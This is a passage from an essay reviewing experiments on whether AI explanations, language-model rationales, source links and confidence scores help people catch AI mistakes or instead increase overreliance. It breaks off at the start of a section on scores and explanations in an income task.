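The simplest reason explanations can appear to improve decisions is that a study has no condition in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without this condition, they could reasonably but wrongly have credited the explanatory rules with the improvement on the income task.

An AI that is far more accurate than its users creates a different problem, even when the control group is right. Bansal and colleagues compiled earlier experiments in which explanations had appeared to help. These are three of them:

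| Task | People alone | People with explained AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 75% | 87% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging fat content | 46% | 74% | 75% |

In each of these studies the AI alone did best, so explanations could have raised people's accuracy merely by leading them to accept more of the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

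Harm from explanations is hard to detect when an experiment includes few AI errors. In the second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each group of 20 students with AI help made only 80 decisions about wrong answers. If two such groups would both correct about 30% of the errors on average, chance could still produce a gap of 14 points between them, or more if some students are consistently better than others. Experiments usually include more right AI answers than wrong ones, so they can find a clear gain on the right answers and miss an equally large loss on the wrong ones.

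Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.64 standard deviations, seven times Haag's average of 0.09. If that average is the true effect, every significant result from such an experiment greatly overestimates it. Detecting an effect that small four times out of five would take about 1,900 people per group. Researchers who run many small experiments and publish the most striking ones can fill a literature with large benefits even if explanations hardly matter. Haag's statistical check found no sign of such selective publication, but it doesn't rule out researchers having chosen the best of several analyses within a paper.

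### Positive results that hold up better

Buçinca and colleagues measured the six-point gain in their nutrition experiment against an AI-only condition with only 19 people. The benefit that Bansal and colleagues found on book reviews is more relevant to judging outputs, because it concerned the AI's mistakes. It came from about 100 people per group, though each person saw only eight mistakes. The benefit didn't lead to a significant overall gain or recur on the other two tasks.

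The strongest positive result comes from a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered ten law school admission questions with help from the language model ChatGPT-5. The model was right on six of the ten, so students would have scored 60% by copying it. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its written rationales scored 72.5%. Students who saw the rationales accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% against 63%) and found the correct answer more often when the AI was wrong (48% against 28%).

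Most of the objections don't apply to this result. The control group saw the AI's answers, the AI was wrong often enough to matter, and greater readiness to accept its answers can't explain better performance on the cases it got wrong. The difference is also statistically significant, even with 20 people per group (p < .001). The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests a copying mistake, but the percentages are consistent with one another.

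The experiment was small and used only ten questions. The researchers did no power analysis in advance, and all participants had a background in science or engineering. Written reasons also don't seem to be enough by themselves. Students who saw arguments written by experts scored 55.5% on the same questions, significantly below those who saw the model's rationales. On the visual puzzles, students with a language model's rationale corrected only 16% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between those groups weren't significant.

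## When an explanation makes an error easier to check

A rationale can expose a wrong answer only if the user reads it, compares it with the case or with what she already knows, notices that something doesn't fit, and acts on it. Suppose the doctor's screen shows "type 3" and a heat map over a ruler beside the tumour. She looks at the map, knows a ruler has no bearing on the diagnosis, concludes that the system had no good reason for its answer, and classifies the image herself.

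Each of these steps can fail. She may skip the map, especially if she already thought the tumour was type 3. If she does look, she may have nothing to compare it with, because a map that highlights the ragged edge shows where the system found its evidence but not whether such an edge means type 2 or type 3. There may also be no mismatch to notice, since a system can rely on the right part of an image and still misjudge it. Even an obvious mismatch doesn't prove the answer wrong. The tumour may be type 3 even if the map highlights the ruler, so a doctor who rejects the answer for that reason alone may make a new mistake, and one who wants to be sure has to diagnose the tumour from scratch.

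### Answers that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify that the AI's answer is correct. In the paper's main example, a person must decide whether there is a way through a maze, and the AI says yes. Without an explanation, she can either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also marks its path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. In many computational problems, too, finding a solution can take extremely long but checking a proposed one is quick. However, a marked path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through, because there may be another path.

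Feature weights for a forecast don't allow such a check. A program might predict that a defendant will reoffend and list how much his age and earlier convictions counted. The list shows the judge what influenced the forecast, but she can't use it to find out whether he will reoffend, which depends partly on things that no record contains. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI gives the same recommendation for two identical loan applications, then one borrower repays and the other defaults. Nobody could have told beforehand which recommendation was wrong.

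Explanations in the same format can let people verify one answer but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is positive, since the rest of it may not be. Fok and Weld also think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer matters less than whether it lets people verify that answer. For example, if an AI shows a path through a maze, people can check that the path is valid without knowing how the AI found it.

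If checking were perfect and free, a user could accept every right answer and solve the remaining cases herself. With $a$ for the AI's accuracy and $h$ for her own, her accuracy would be:

$$a + (1 - a) \times h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI classifies only 10% of images correctly. A person who is right 80% of the time working alone would still rise to 82%, and one who is right 50% of the time would rise to 55%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the first person would reach 96%. The formula assumes that people do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, so its results are too high if the person and the AI struggle with the same blurred images.

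To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21, the explanation neither let people verify the answer nor produced such a gain. In the other three, people working with the AI also outperformed both, but they did so even without explanations.

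This match is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they class the written arguments that Bansal and colleagues showed for law school questions as unverifiable, but a careful reader can check such an argument against the question. Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit from a language model's arguments on the same type of question.

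Using a model simple enough to show in full doesn't solve the problem. Fok and Weld list an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people predicted apartment prices, among the experiments that found no joint gain. They also cite it as evidence that people don't make significantly better decisions with an inherently interpretable model than with explanations that approximate a more complex one.

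### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the related idea that an explanation makes checking an AI's answer more attractive only if it substantially reduces the effort of checking. They propose that people choose, not always consciously, between accepting the answer, checking it and doing the task alone. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. Someone judging the nutrients on a plate, for example, gains little from a list of ingredients that she must assess one by one.

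The experiments involved 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable, and a simulated AI recommended one. It was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. When it was wrong, the path it gave as its explanation went through a wall. The first four studies measured overreliance:

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Overreliance |
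|---|---|---|
| Marked path or no explanation, in small, medium and large mazes | 340 | Lower with the path in large mazes; no clear difference in small or medium ones |
| Marked path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 340, half of them from the first study | Lower with the marked path in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the path made the error, in large mazes | 286, of whom 31 were new | Lowest (0%) when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
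| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer, in large mazes | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

In an exploratory analysis of the first study, the marked path also raised overall accuracy on large mazes compared with the AI-only condition. Written directions contained the same information as the path, but people who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. Checking was still hard work because they had to trace each direction through the maze themselves.

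The 0% result comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers. It also depends on the program detecting when its own path crosses a wall. Few real systems could offer a check like this, and a program that could would not need to recommend that exit.

The bonus provides the best evidence that people were choosing whether to check the AI. A marked path might reduce overreliance by making a very hard check possible, whereas a bonus changes only how much a right answer is worth. If the AI is wrong in one maze out of five, a perfect check prevents one mistake every five mazes, so it is worth roughly 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. A more accurate AI gives people less reason to check. If it were wrong in one maze out of 50, a perfect check would be worth roughly 1 cent per maze even with the larger bonus.

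In a fifth study, 76 people chose repeatedly between working with an unexplained suggestion for 100 credits and an explained one for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for a marked path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a marked path than for written directions. The sums were tiny (100 credits were worth at most 10 cents), but the preferences fit the theory. Unlike in the nutrition experiments, people preferred the explanations that reduced their overreliance.

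Mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations, because a marked path contains everything needed to check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that common methods such as feature weights give only a rough idea of how a model works and don't necessarily show whether its answer is true. They also don't know whether their results apply when the stakes are high or the right answer is uncertain. A doctor has more at stake than the study's 50 cents, but a heat map may not make the AI's answer any easier for her to check.

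### How closely people read explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that didn't go as planned. Online participants used grades, family background and other data to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. The others also saw how much each piece of data had counted, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

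For some participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling them to show they had read it by choosing the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Although these participants had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% failed this one. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation before giving their final answer.

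The 87% figure exaggerates how little people read. Spillner and colleagues say in retrospect that the test was too well hidden, and it appeared only in an easy case where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. People spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. They may reasonably have saved their attention for disagreements, but then an explanation can't help them catch errors they share with the AI.

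When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. Their sensitivity was about 0.4, similar to that in the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed. When shown text, people with no previous experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Among people with experience, the figures were 37% and 51%.

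Text and bar charts seemed to make people switch more often than highlighting or no explanation did, but some of the difference may come from the AI's suggestions. The researchers tested text and charts in a second round with a trained classifier, whereas in the first round they had chosen the suggestions by hand and then created explanations to fit them.

### What people compare an explanation with

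People who read an explanation need something to compare it with. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a short biography described. Most participants had experience with machine learning. They first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same 16 with predictions from a trained classifier, which was right on 10. As explanations, they saw feature weights for half the cases and the two most similar cases from the training data for the other half, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each similar case.

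Participants overruled the AI for three kinds of reason. Some already had a strong view, such as one who rejected a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that hauling private goods can pay well. Others disagreed with the AI's explanation, for instance because they thought it gave age too little weight. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case. None of these reasons guaranteed a better decision. A few participants started with the right answer, which matched the AI's prediction, but changed it because they disagreed with part of the explanation.

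When shown similar cases, people were right 71% of the time on both tasks. When shown feature weights, they were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on professions, compared with about 60% alone. When the AI was wrong and participants had been right alone, they kept the right answer only about 42% of the time with feature weights. Several participants in this position said they had little idea themselves and deferred to the AI. One said the highlighting led him to scan the coloured words instead of reading more of the biography.

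Chen and colleagues' counts suggest how similar cases helped. Participants saw 78 wrong predictions with this kind of explanation. In 23 of them, the AI had also misclassified both similar cases, and participants gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they did so only 14 times. The AI was never right when it had misclassified both similar cases, so in this study those misclassifications were a reliable sign that its prediction was wrong.

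The similar cases also gave users new information, because they came with the true answers for other people. Guo and colleagues' argument that explanations can't help an ideal user doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a program derives the explanations from the case and the AI's answer. Similar cases can show that the AI's answer deserves little confidence, and sometimes what a better answer would be, even though they don't let anyone verify a stranger's income in Fok and Weld's strict sense.

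These results need confirmation in a larger experiment. No condition showed people the AI's prediction alone, so adding similar cases may have helped no more than the prediction itself. People had also already judged every case once before they got the AI's help, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual.

### When transparency increases trust

An explanation can also change how people regard the AI as a whole. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. All of them saw a trained classifier's answer, and 102 also saw feature weights. The classifier was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right on only half of the experiment's cases, no better than chance. On average, the advice led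 participants to correct 0.6 wrong answers and give up 1.0 right ones.

People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Those who trusted it more or held it more responsible abandoned more right answers. When the analysis controlled for trust and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer right answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people resist bad advice but also makes them more likely to follow it, because they trust the AI more and hold it more responsible.

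The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility after all 12 decisions. Someone who had often followed the AI might have called it competent to justify having done so. The explanations themselves had little measurable effect on overreliance. Their correlation with the number of right answers participants abandoned was 0.105, which corresponds to about 0.3 more abandoned answers per person and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .14).

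In Matschak and colleagues' study, people who found the AI transparent switched to its answer more often, much like those who gave high ratings in He and colleagues' loan experiment. The overall association was almost identical when the AI's answer was right (0.174) and when it was wrong (0.173), although Matschak and colleagues stress that transparency affected mistakes more than corrections.

### Making people think before they accept

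If people skip explanations or treat them as a general sign of competence, a designer can change when and how the advice appears. Such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt a quick judgment at the moment of decision, as checklists and diagnostic pauses do in medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each.

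One group had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answers. Another waited 30 seconds for the advice and was told on screen that the AI was processing the image. A third saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Another group worked without AI.

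Taken together, the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explained advice immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better without AI. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test AI advice without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether forcing made people use the explanations better or would have worked just as well without them.

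Forcing may also make people reject good advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the experiment, participants also relied less on the AI's correct suggestions. Part of the benefit could therefore come from people being less willing to accept any suggestion.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which it improved performance, and a 2022 study of clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues in which it made people less likely to agree with the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who had taken longer over their first answer were less likely to change it. This reluctance may not have been justified, since first answers that took more than 20 seconds were no more accurate than those that took less than two (about 65% in both cases),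 although people probably also took longer over harder cases. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording an independent answer first as a safeguard, but their own participants gave first answers and still abandoned more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

#### Lower ratings and unequal benefits

Participants in the forcing experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They found these designs more difficult, liked them less and trusted the AI less. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account could explain both the lower ratings and the lower overreliance, because with forcing it takes more effort to accept the AI's answer. A marked path instead makes checking easier, which is preferable where the task allows it.

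Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing gave more benefit, on average, to people who scored higher on Need for Cognition, a personality trait that describes how motivated someone is to think hard. The people who most need a push to examine the advice may therefore gain least from forcing. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of a marked path depended on this trait when the mazes were large. In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, the path made less difference to people who scored higher, perhaps because they were already checking the AI's answers without it.

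#### Evidence without a recommendation

A system can also withhold its recommendation and show only evidence. In the tumour example, the screen might list the ragged edge as a reason for type 3 and the even colour as a reason for type 2, and leave the doctor to weigh them. Fok and Weld suggest that this could keep people from fixing on the AI's answer, because they have to reach their own. Each case then takes more time and effort. Spillner and colleagues propose a version in which the user explains her own decision and consults the model about how particular features might affect the outcome.

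When a system gives no recommendation, researchers can't measure overreliance by counting how often people accept wrong ones. They have to compare the accuracy of people who see only the evidence with that of people who see a recommendation, and look separately at the cases the underlying model would have got wrong. The evidence can still mislead. If the model has mistaken a shadow for a ragged edge, a doctor who trusts the list may choose type 3 even though the system never recommended it.

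## Written rationales from language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why an answer to a factual question was correct. They did this for 12 questions, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, and ChatGPT produced a paragraph of reasons each time. The researchers then had 308 people rate, from 1 to 7, how well the responses justified their answers. Explanations without source links averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

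These paragraphs could not describe how ChatGPT had chosen the answer, because the researchers had chosen it. In normal use, the model both chooses the answer and explains it, but its reasons may still be plausible without being faithful to how it made the choice.

Checking the facts in a written rationale is hard when invented details look just like true ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for games won. ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third when asked to argue for the claim, but correctly wrote that he ranks fifth when asked to argue against it. A reader who saw only the argument for the claim and knew little about baseball would have no reason to doubt it.

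### Explanations compared with the evidence itself

Si and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each 20 claims to judge as true or false. Half of the claims were false, and all were written to mislead. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. A third saw a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The model had received the same passages and was right on 78% of the claims.

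| | Claims only | Wikipedia passages | Model's verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People given explanations were as accurate as people given passages, and they took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the model's verdict was wrong, they accepted it 65% of the time and did significantly worse than people with no help.

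The tie in overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If people's accuracy in the last two rows stayed the same, explanations would produce higher overall accuracy than passages if the model were right on more than about 70% of claims.

Showing both the passages and the explanation did not solve the problem. People in that group took 2.7 minutes per claim and were right on 43% of the claims that the model got wrong, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone. (A fifth group saw arguments for both answers.)

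Each group had only 16 people. No one saw the model's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons misled people or whether they would have accepted the verdict alone just as often.

### What the text adds to the answer

Three later experiments included an AI-only condition. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The AI answered half of the questions correctly.

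In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 supplied recommendations, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right on 80% of them.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars each judged whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. They received advice that GPT-5.1 had generated from photographs and technical specifications. The advice was right for 75% of the cars.

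The table compares people who saw only the AI's answer with people who also saw a written explanation. The sensitivity figures come from applying the signal detection formula to the average acceptance rates.

| Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, without source links | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | -0.33 → -0.17 |
| Tutors' praise | 83% → 86% | 71% → 77% | 0.41 → 0.35 |
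| Used-car prices | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% | 0.27 → 0.35 |

With written explanations, people accepted more right answers in every experiment, and also somewhat more wrong ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (sensitivity) barely changed. Sensitivity was negative for the factual questions because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

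#### Higher accuracy without better judgment

The used-car experiment shows how explanations can raise accuracy without helping people catch mistakes. Half of the participants saw only the AI's overall advice, and the other half also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the share of correct final decisions. Explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points among participants who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points among those who also saw the separate verdicts.

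Across both halves, people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .515). The benefit came from correct advice, which people followed 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, this increase added about 3.5 points to overall accuracy, while the small drop in overriding wrong advice lowered it by about 0.6 points.

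Mishra and colleagues do not interpret this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If explanations had helped, they should have increased acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice, but the two effects did not differ significantly (p = .39).

The experiment can't rule out that explanations modestly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, and the confidence interval for the effect of explanations on the odds of overriding it runs from a 31% decrease to a 20% increase. The evidence for an overall gain in accuracy is also modest, since the gain was significant in a one-sided test (p = .025) but its two-sided confidence interval just touches no effect.

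According to Mishra and colleagues, the result may be because the explanations described how the system reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. A paragraph about mileage and paintwork doesn't establish what a car is worth. The lack of evidence may also explain the contrast with Cohen and colleagues' students, who caught more mistakes when they could check ChatGPT-5's reasons against a law school question.

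Showing people the separate verdicts from photographs and specifications also made them more willing to follow the advice, but only when the two verdicts agreed. In those cases, they overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the overall advice alone. The agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake.

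#### Text and highlights

The tutoring experiment also tested highlighting the parts of the praise that GPT-4 labeled effective. Written explanations significantly reduced underreliance and increased overreliance (p = .004 for both), while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither significantly improved participants' accuracy. Participants spent about 6 or 7 seconds on each case with only the recommendation and between 10 and 13 seconds with any kind of explanation.

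The adults without tutoring experience followed GPT-4 more often than the trained tutors did. They accepted more of its mistakes but still scored higher overall (75% versus 71%), because it was usually right. Both groups would have scored 80% if they had always followed it.

Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations with each type of display, and these were hard cases that people working alone also got wrong more than half the time. The first five recommendations were always right, so participants may have trusted GPT-4 more than if it had made an early mistake.

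### Links to sources

Kim and colleagues also added three source links to half of the responses. Since the AI was right half the time, people's overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy when the AI was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
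| Answer and links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

With links, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 32% to 23%.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and participants opened at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time when they clicked a link and 24% when they didn't. They also spent about twice as long on questions where they clicked. It is unclear how much the sources themselves helped, since people who choose to check may be more careful in other ways.

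People accepted 63% of wrong answers even after opening a source. That rate is high given that the sources were real and relevant, and the researchers found them mostly accurate. Real systems may do worse. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources didn't support.

Links can also make an answer look credible to someone who never opens them. Some participants wrote that the presence of sources had this effect, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no links. A system that added impressive but irrelevant links to its wrong answers might therefore increase overreliance, although the experiment didn't test this.

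### Evidence from the question

In the examples so far, the evidence is on another page or cannot be found, but an explanation can also cite material the user already has in front of her. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied such explanations in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players. Teams first agreed on an answer, then saw answers and explanations from two AI agents and gave a final answer. Other people had built the 16 agents from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents varied widely in accuracy.

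Across 1,440 such decisions, teams were right 43% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 82% afterwards. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59% of the time. Every AI answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching (abandoning a wrong first answer) by 12%. They don't give the rate without such explanations or specify whether 12% means percentage points or a relative increase. If teams would otherwise have abandoned 50 of 100 wrong first answers, they would abandon 62 if the increase is in percentage points and 56 if it is relative.

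The 12% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. When a team's first answer was wrong and at least one agent had the right one, the team failed to switch only 3.9% of the time, which leaves little room for a 12-point improvement. Teams that were confident in their wrong answers failed to switch 16.9% of the time, so the 12% may apply mainly to them, but this is a guess.

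The figure also doesn't establish that citing clues caused people to switch, because the researchers didn't randomly assign explanations with and without clues. Agents may cite clues more often on easier questions, or better agents may both cite more clues and give answers that players recognise as right. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their tournament data can't establish causes.

Players also rarely named an explanation as the reason for their choice. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and coded how teams chose among competing answers when they revised their own. Teams based only about 30 of 682 revisions on an explanation, and their final answer was right in 83% of those cases. They relied much more often on their own knowledge or on agreement between the two agents.

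### Displayed reasoning traces

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an interface can show these steps to the user. Such a reasoning trace needs the same tests of faithfulness as a rationale written afterwards, because it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. It also gives the user more steps to check and more text to read.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to chains of reasoning, some of which contained deliberate errors. People's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed with the model or trusted it more also noticed fewer errors. Readers often failed to notice when a step was missing, perhaps because they filled it in themselves.

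People may trust the model because they missed its errors, which leaves them no reason to distrust it. The association between trust and missed errors therefore doesn't show that trust makes people careless. The finding is also stronger evidence about trust than about appropriate reliance, because someone can spot a flaw in the reasoning without rejecting a wrong answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a design that can separate these effects. Participants judge eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earn 25 cents for each correct judgment. They also rate statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs." One of the five conditions shows the reasoning trace, and another gives reasons for and against the answer. Someone who accepts every answer earns half the bonus, so trusting the AI more raises earnings only if people also get better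 at choosing which answers to accept.

### What a reader can check

Written rationales differ in how much they let a reader verify without solving the whole problem again.

| Part of the text | What the reader needs to check it | What remains uncertain if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The original text | Whether the quoted words support the answer |
| Source link | Time to open and read the source | Whether the source is accurate and complete |
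| Calculation | The method and the arithmetic | Whether the starting figures are true |
| Internal consistency | Only the explanation | Whether any of it is true |

Quotations can persuade people who don't check them. In the fact-checking experiment, people often said they had trusted explanations because they looked convincing, especially when they included quotations from the retrieved passages. This happened even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. People who saw only the explanation couldn't compare the quotations with the passages.

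The quiz tournaments suggest that players had a similar weakness. The presence of quotation marks in an explanation predicted with 70% accuracy which of two explanations a team would choose, but only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. Gor and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well each explanation cited specific clues as evidence. This rating predicted with 74% accuracy whether the answer was right, and was also among the better predictors of what players chose. Citing a clue and saying how it leads to the answer therefore seems more informative than quotation marks alone, although the ratings came from a language model, not independent experts.

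A reader can use an agent's calculation to find the right answer as well as the mistake. One quiz question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent used the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon. A player who knows that the atomic numbers are 5 and 9 can work out that the midpoint is 7, nitrogen. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept its answer.

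A rationale with correct arithmetic can still reach a wrong answer if it starts from a false assumption. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources.

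Internal contradictions are the easiest of these problems to find, because the reader needs only the text. In the fact-checking experiment, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that he died in Massachusetts and that his grave was in the Bronx. When people who had only the explanation correctly rejected a wrong verdict, such a contradiction was the reason in 41% of cases. When people who also had the Wikipedia passages did so, they relied on the passages in 64% of cases and on contradictions in 16%.

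Many people still miss contradictions in an explanation or accept the answer despite them. In one example from Kim and colleagues' main experiment, the answer was that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but the explanation gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

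Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planned these contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the questions. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a bad explanation.

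## Confidence scores

Checking a written rationale takes time and some knowledge of the subject. A confidence score is much quicker to read because it reduces the system's uncertainty to one number. The 78% on the doctor's screen doesn't describe anything she can check against the tumour's edge, but if the score is well calibrated, the system is right on about 78 of every 100 images with that score.

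### Where the number comes from

A classifier usually computes a probability for each possible answer, recommends the most probable answer and reports that answer's probability as its confidence. With two possible answers, the score is between 50% and 100%, because a system that gave one answer a 40% chance would recommend the other.

With a language model, a developer can also ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of matching answers as the score, so 14 identical answers out of 20 would give 70%. Another method is to prompt the model to state its confidence in figures or words. Agreement is misleading if the model makes the same mistake every time, and stated confidence is generated text that may not match how often the model is right. A prediction set shows uncertainty by listing more answers when confidence is lower, instead of giving a single number.

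### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge scores on two qualities. A score is calibrated if it agrees with the actual share of right answers, so that the system is right on 80% of the cases it marks as 80%. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. These three invented systems each classify 20 images and get 15 right:

| System | Scores and results | Calibration error | Discrimination |
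|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% on all 20 images (15 right) | 0 points | 50% |
| B | 90% on 10 images (9 right), 60% on 10 (6 right) | 0 points | 70% |
| C | 99% on 10 images (9 right), 90% on 10 (6 right) | 19.5 points | 70% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. To get the calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar scores and average the gaps between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

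$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{average score}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. For system C, the gaps are 9 and 30 points, and each group contains half the images, so the error is 19.5 points.

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help a doctor decide which images to examine more closely. System C sorts its answers as well as B does, but a doctor who takes a score of 90% literally will expect one error in ten answers when there are actually four. She could learn that 90% is a low score for this system if someone tells her the true diagnoses.

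### Scores and explanations in an income task

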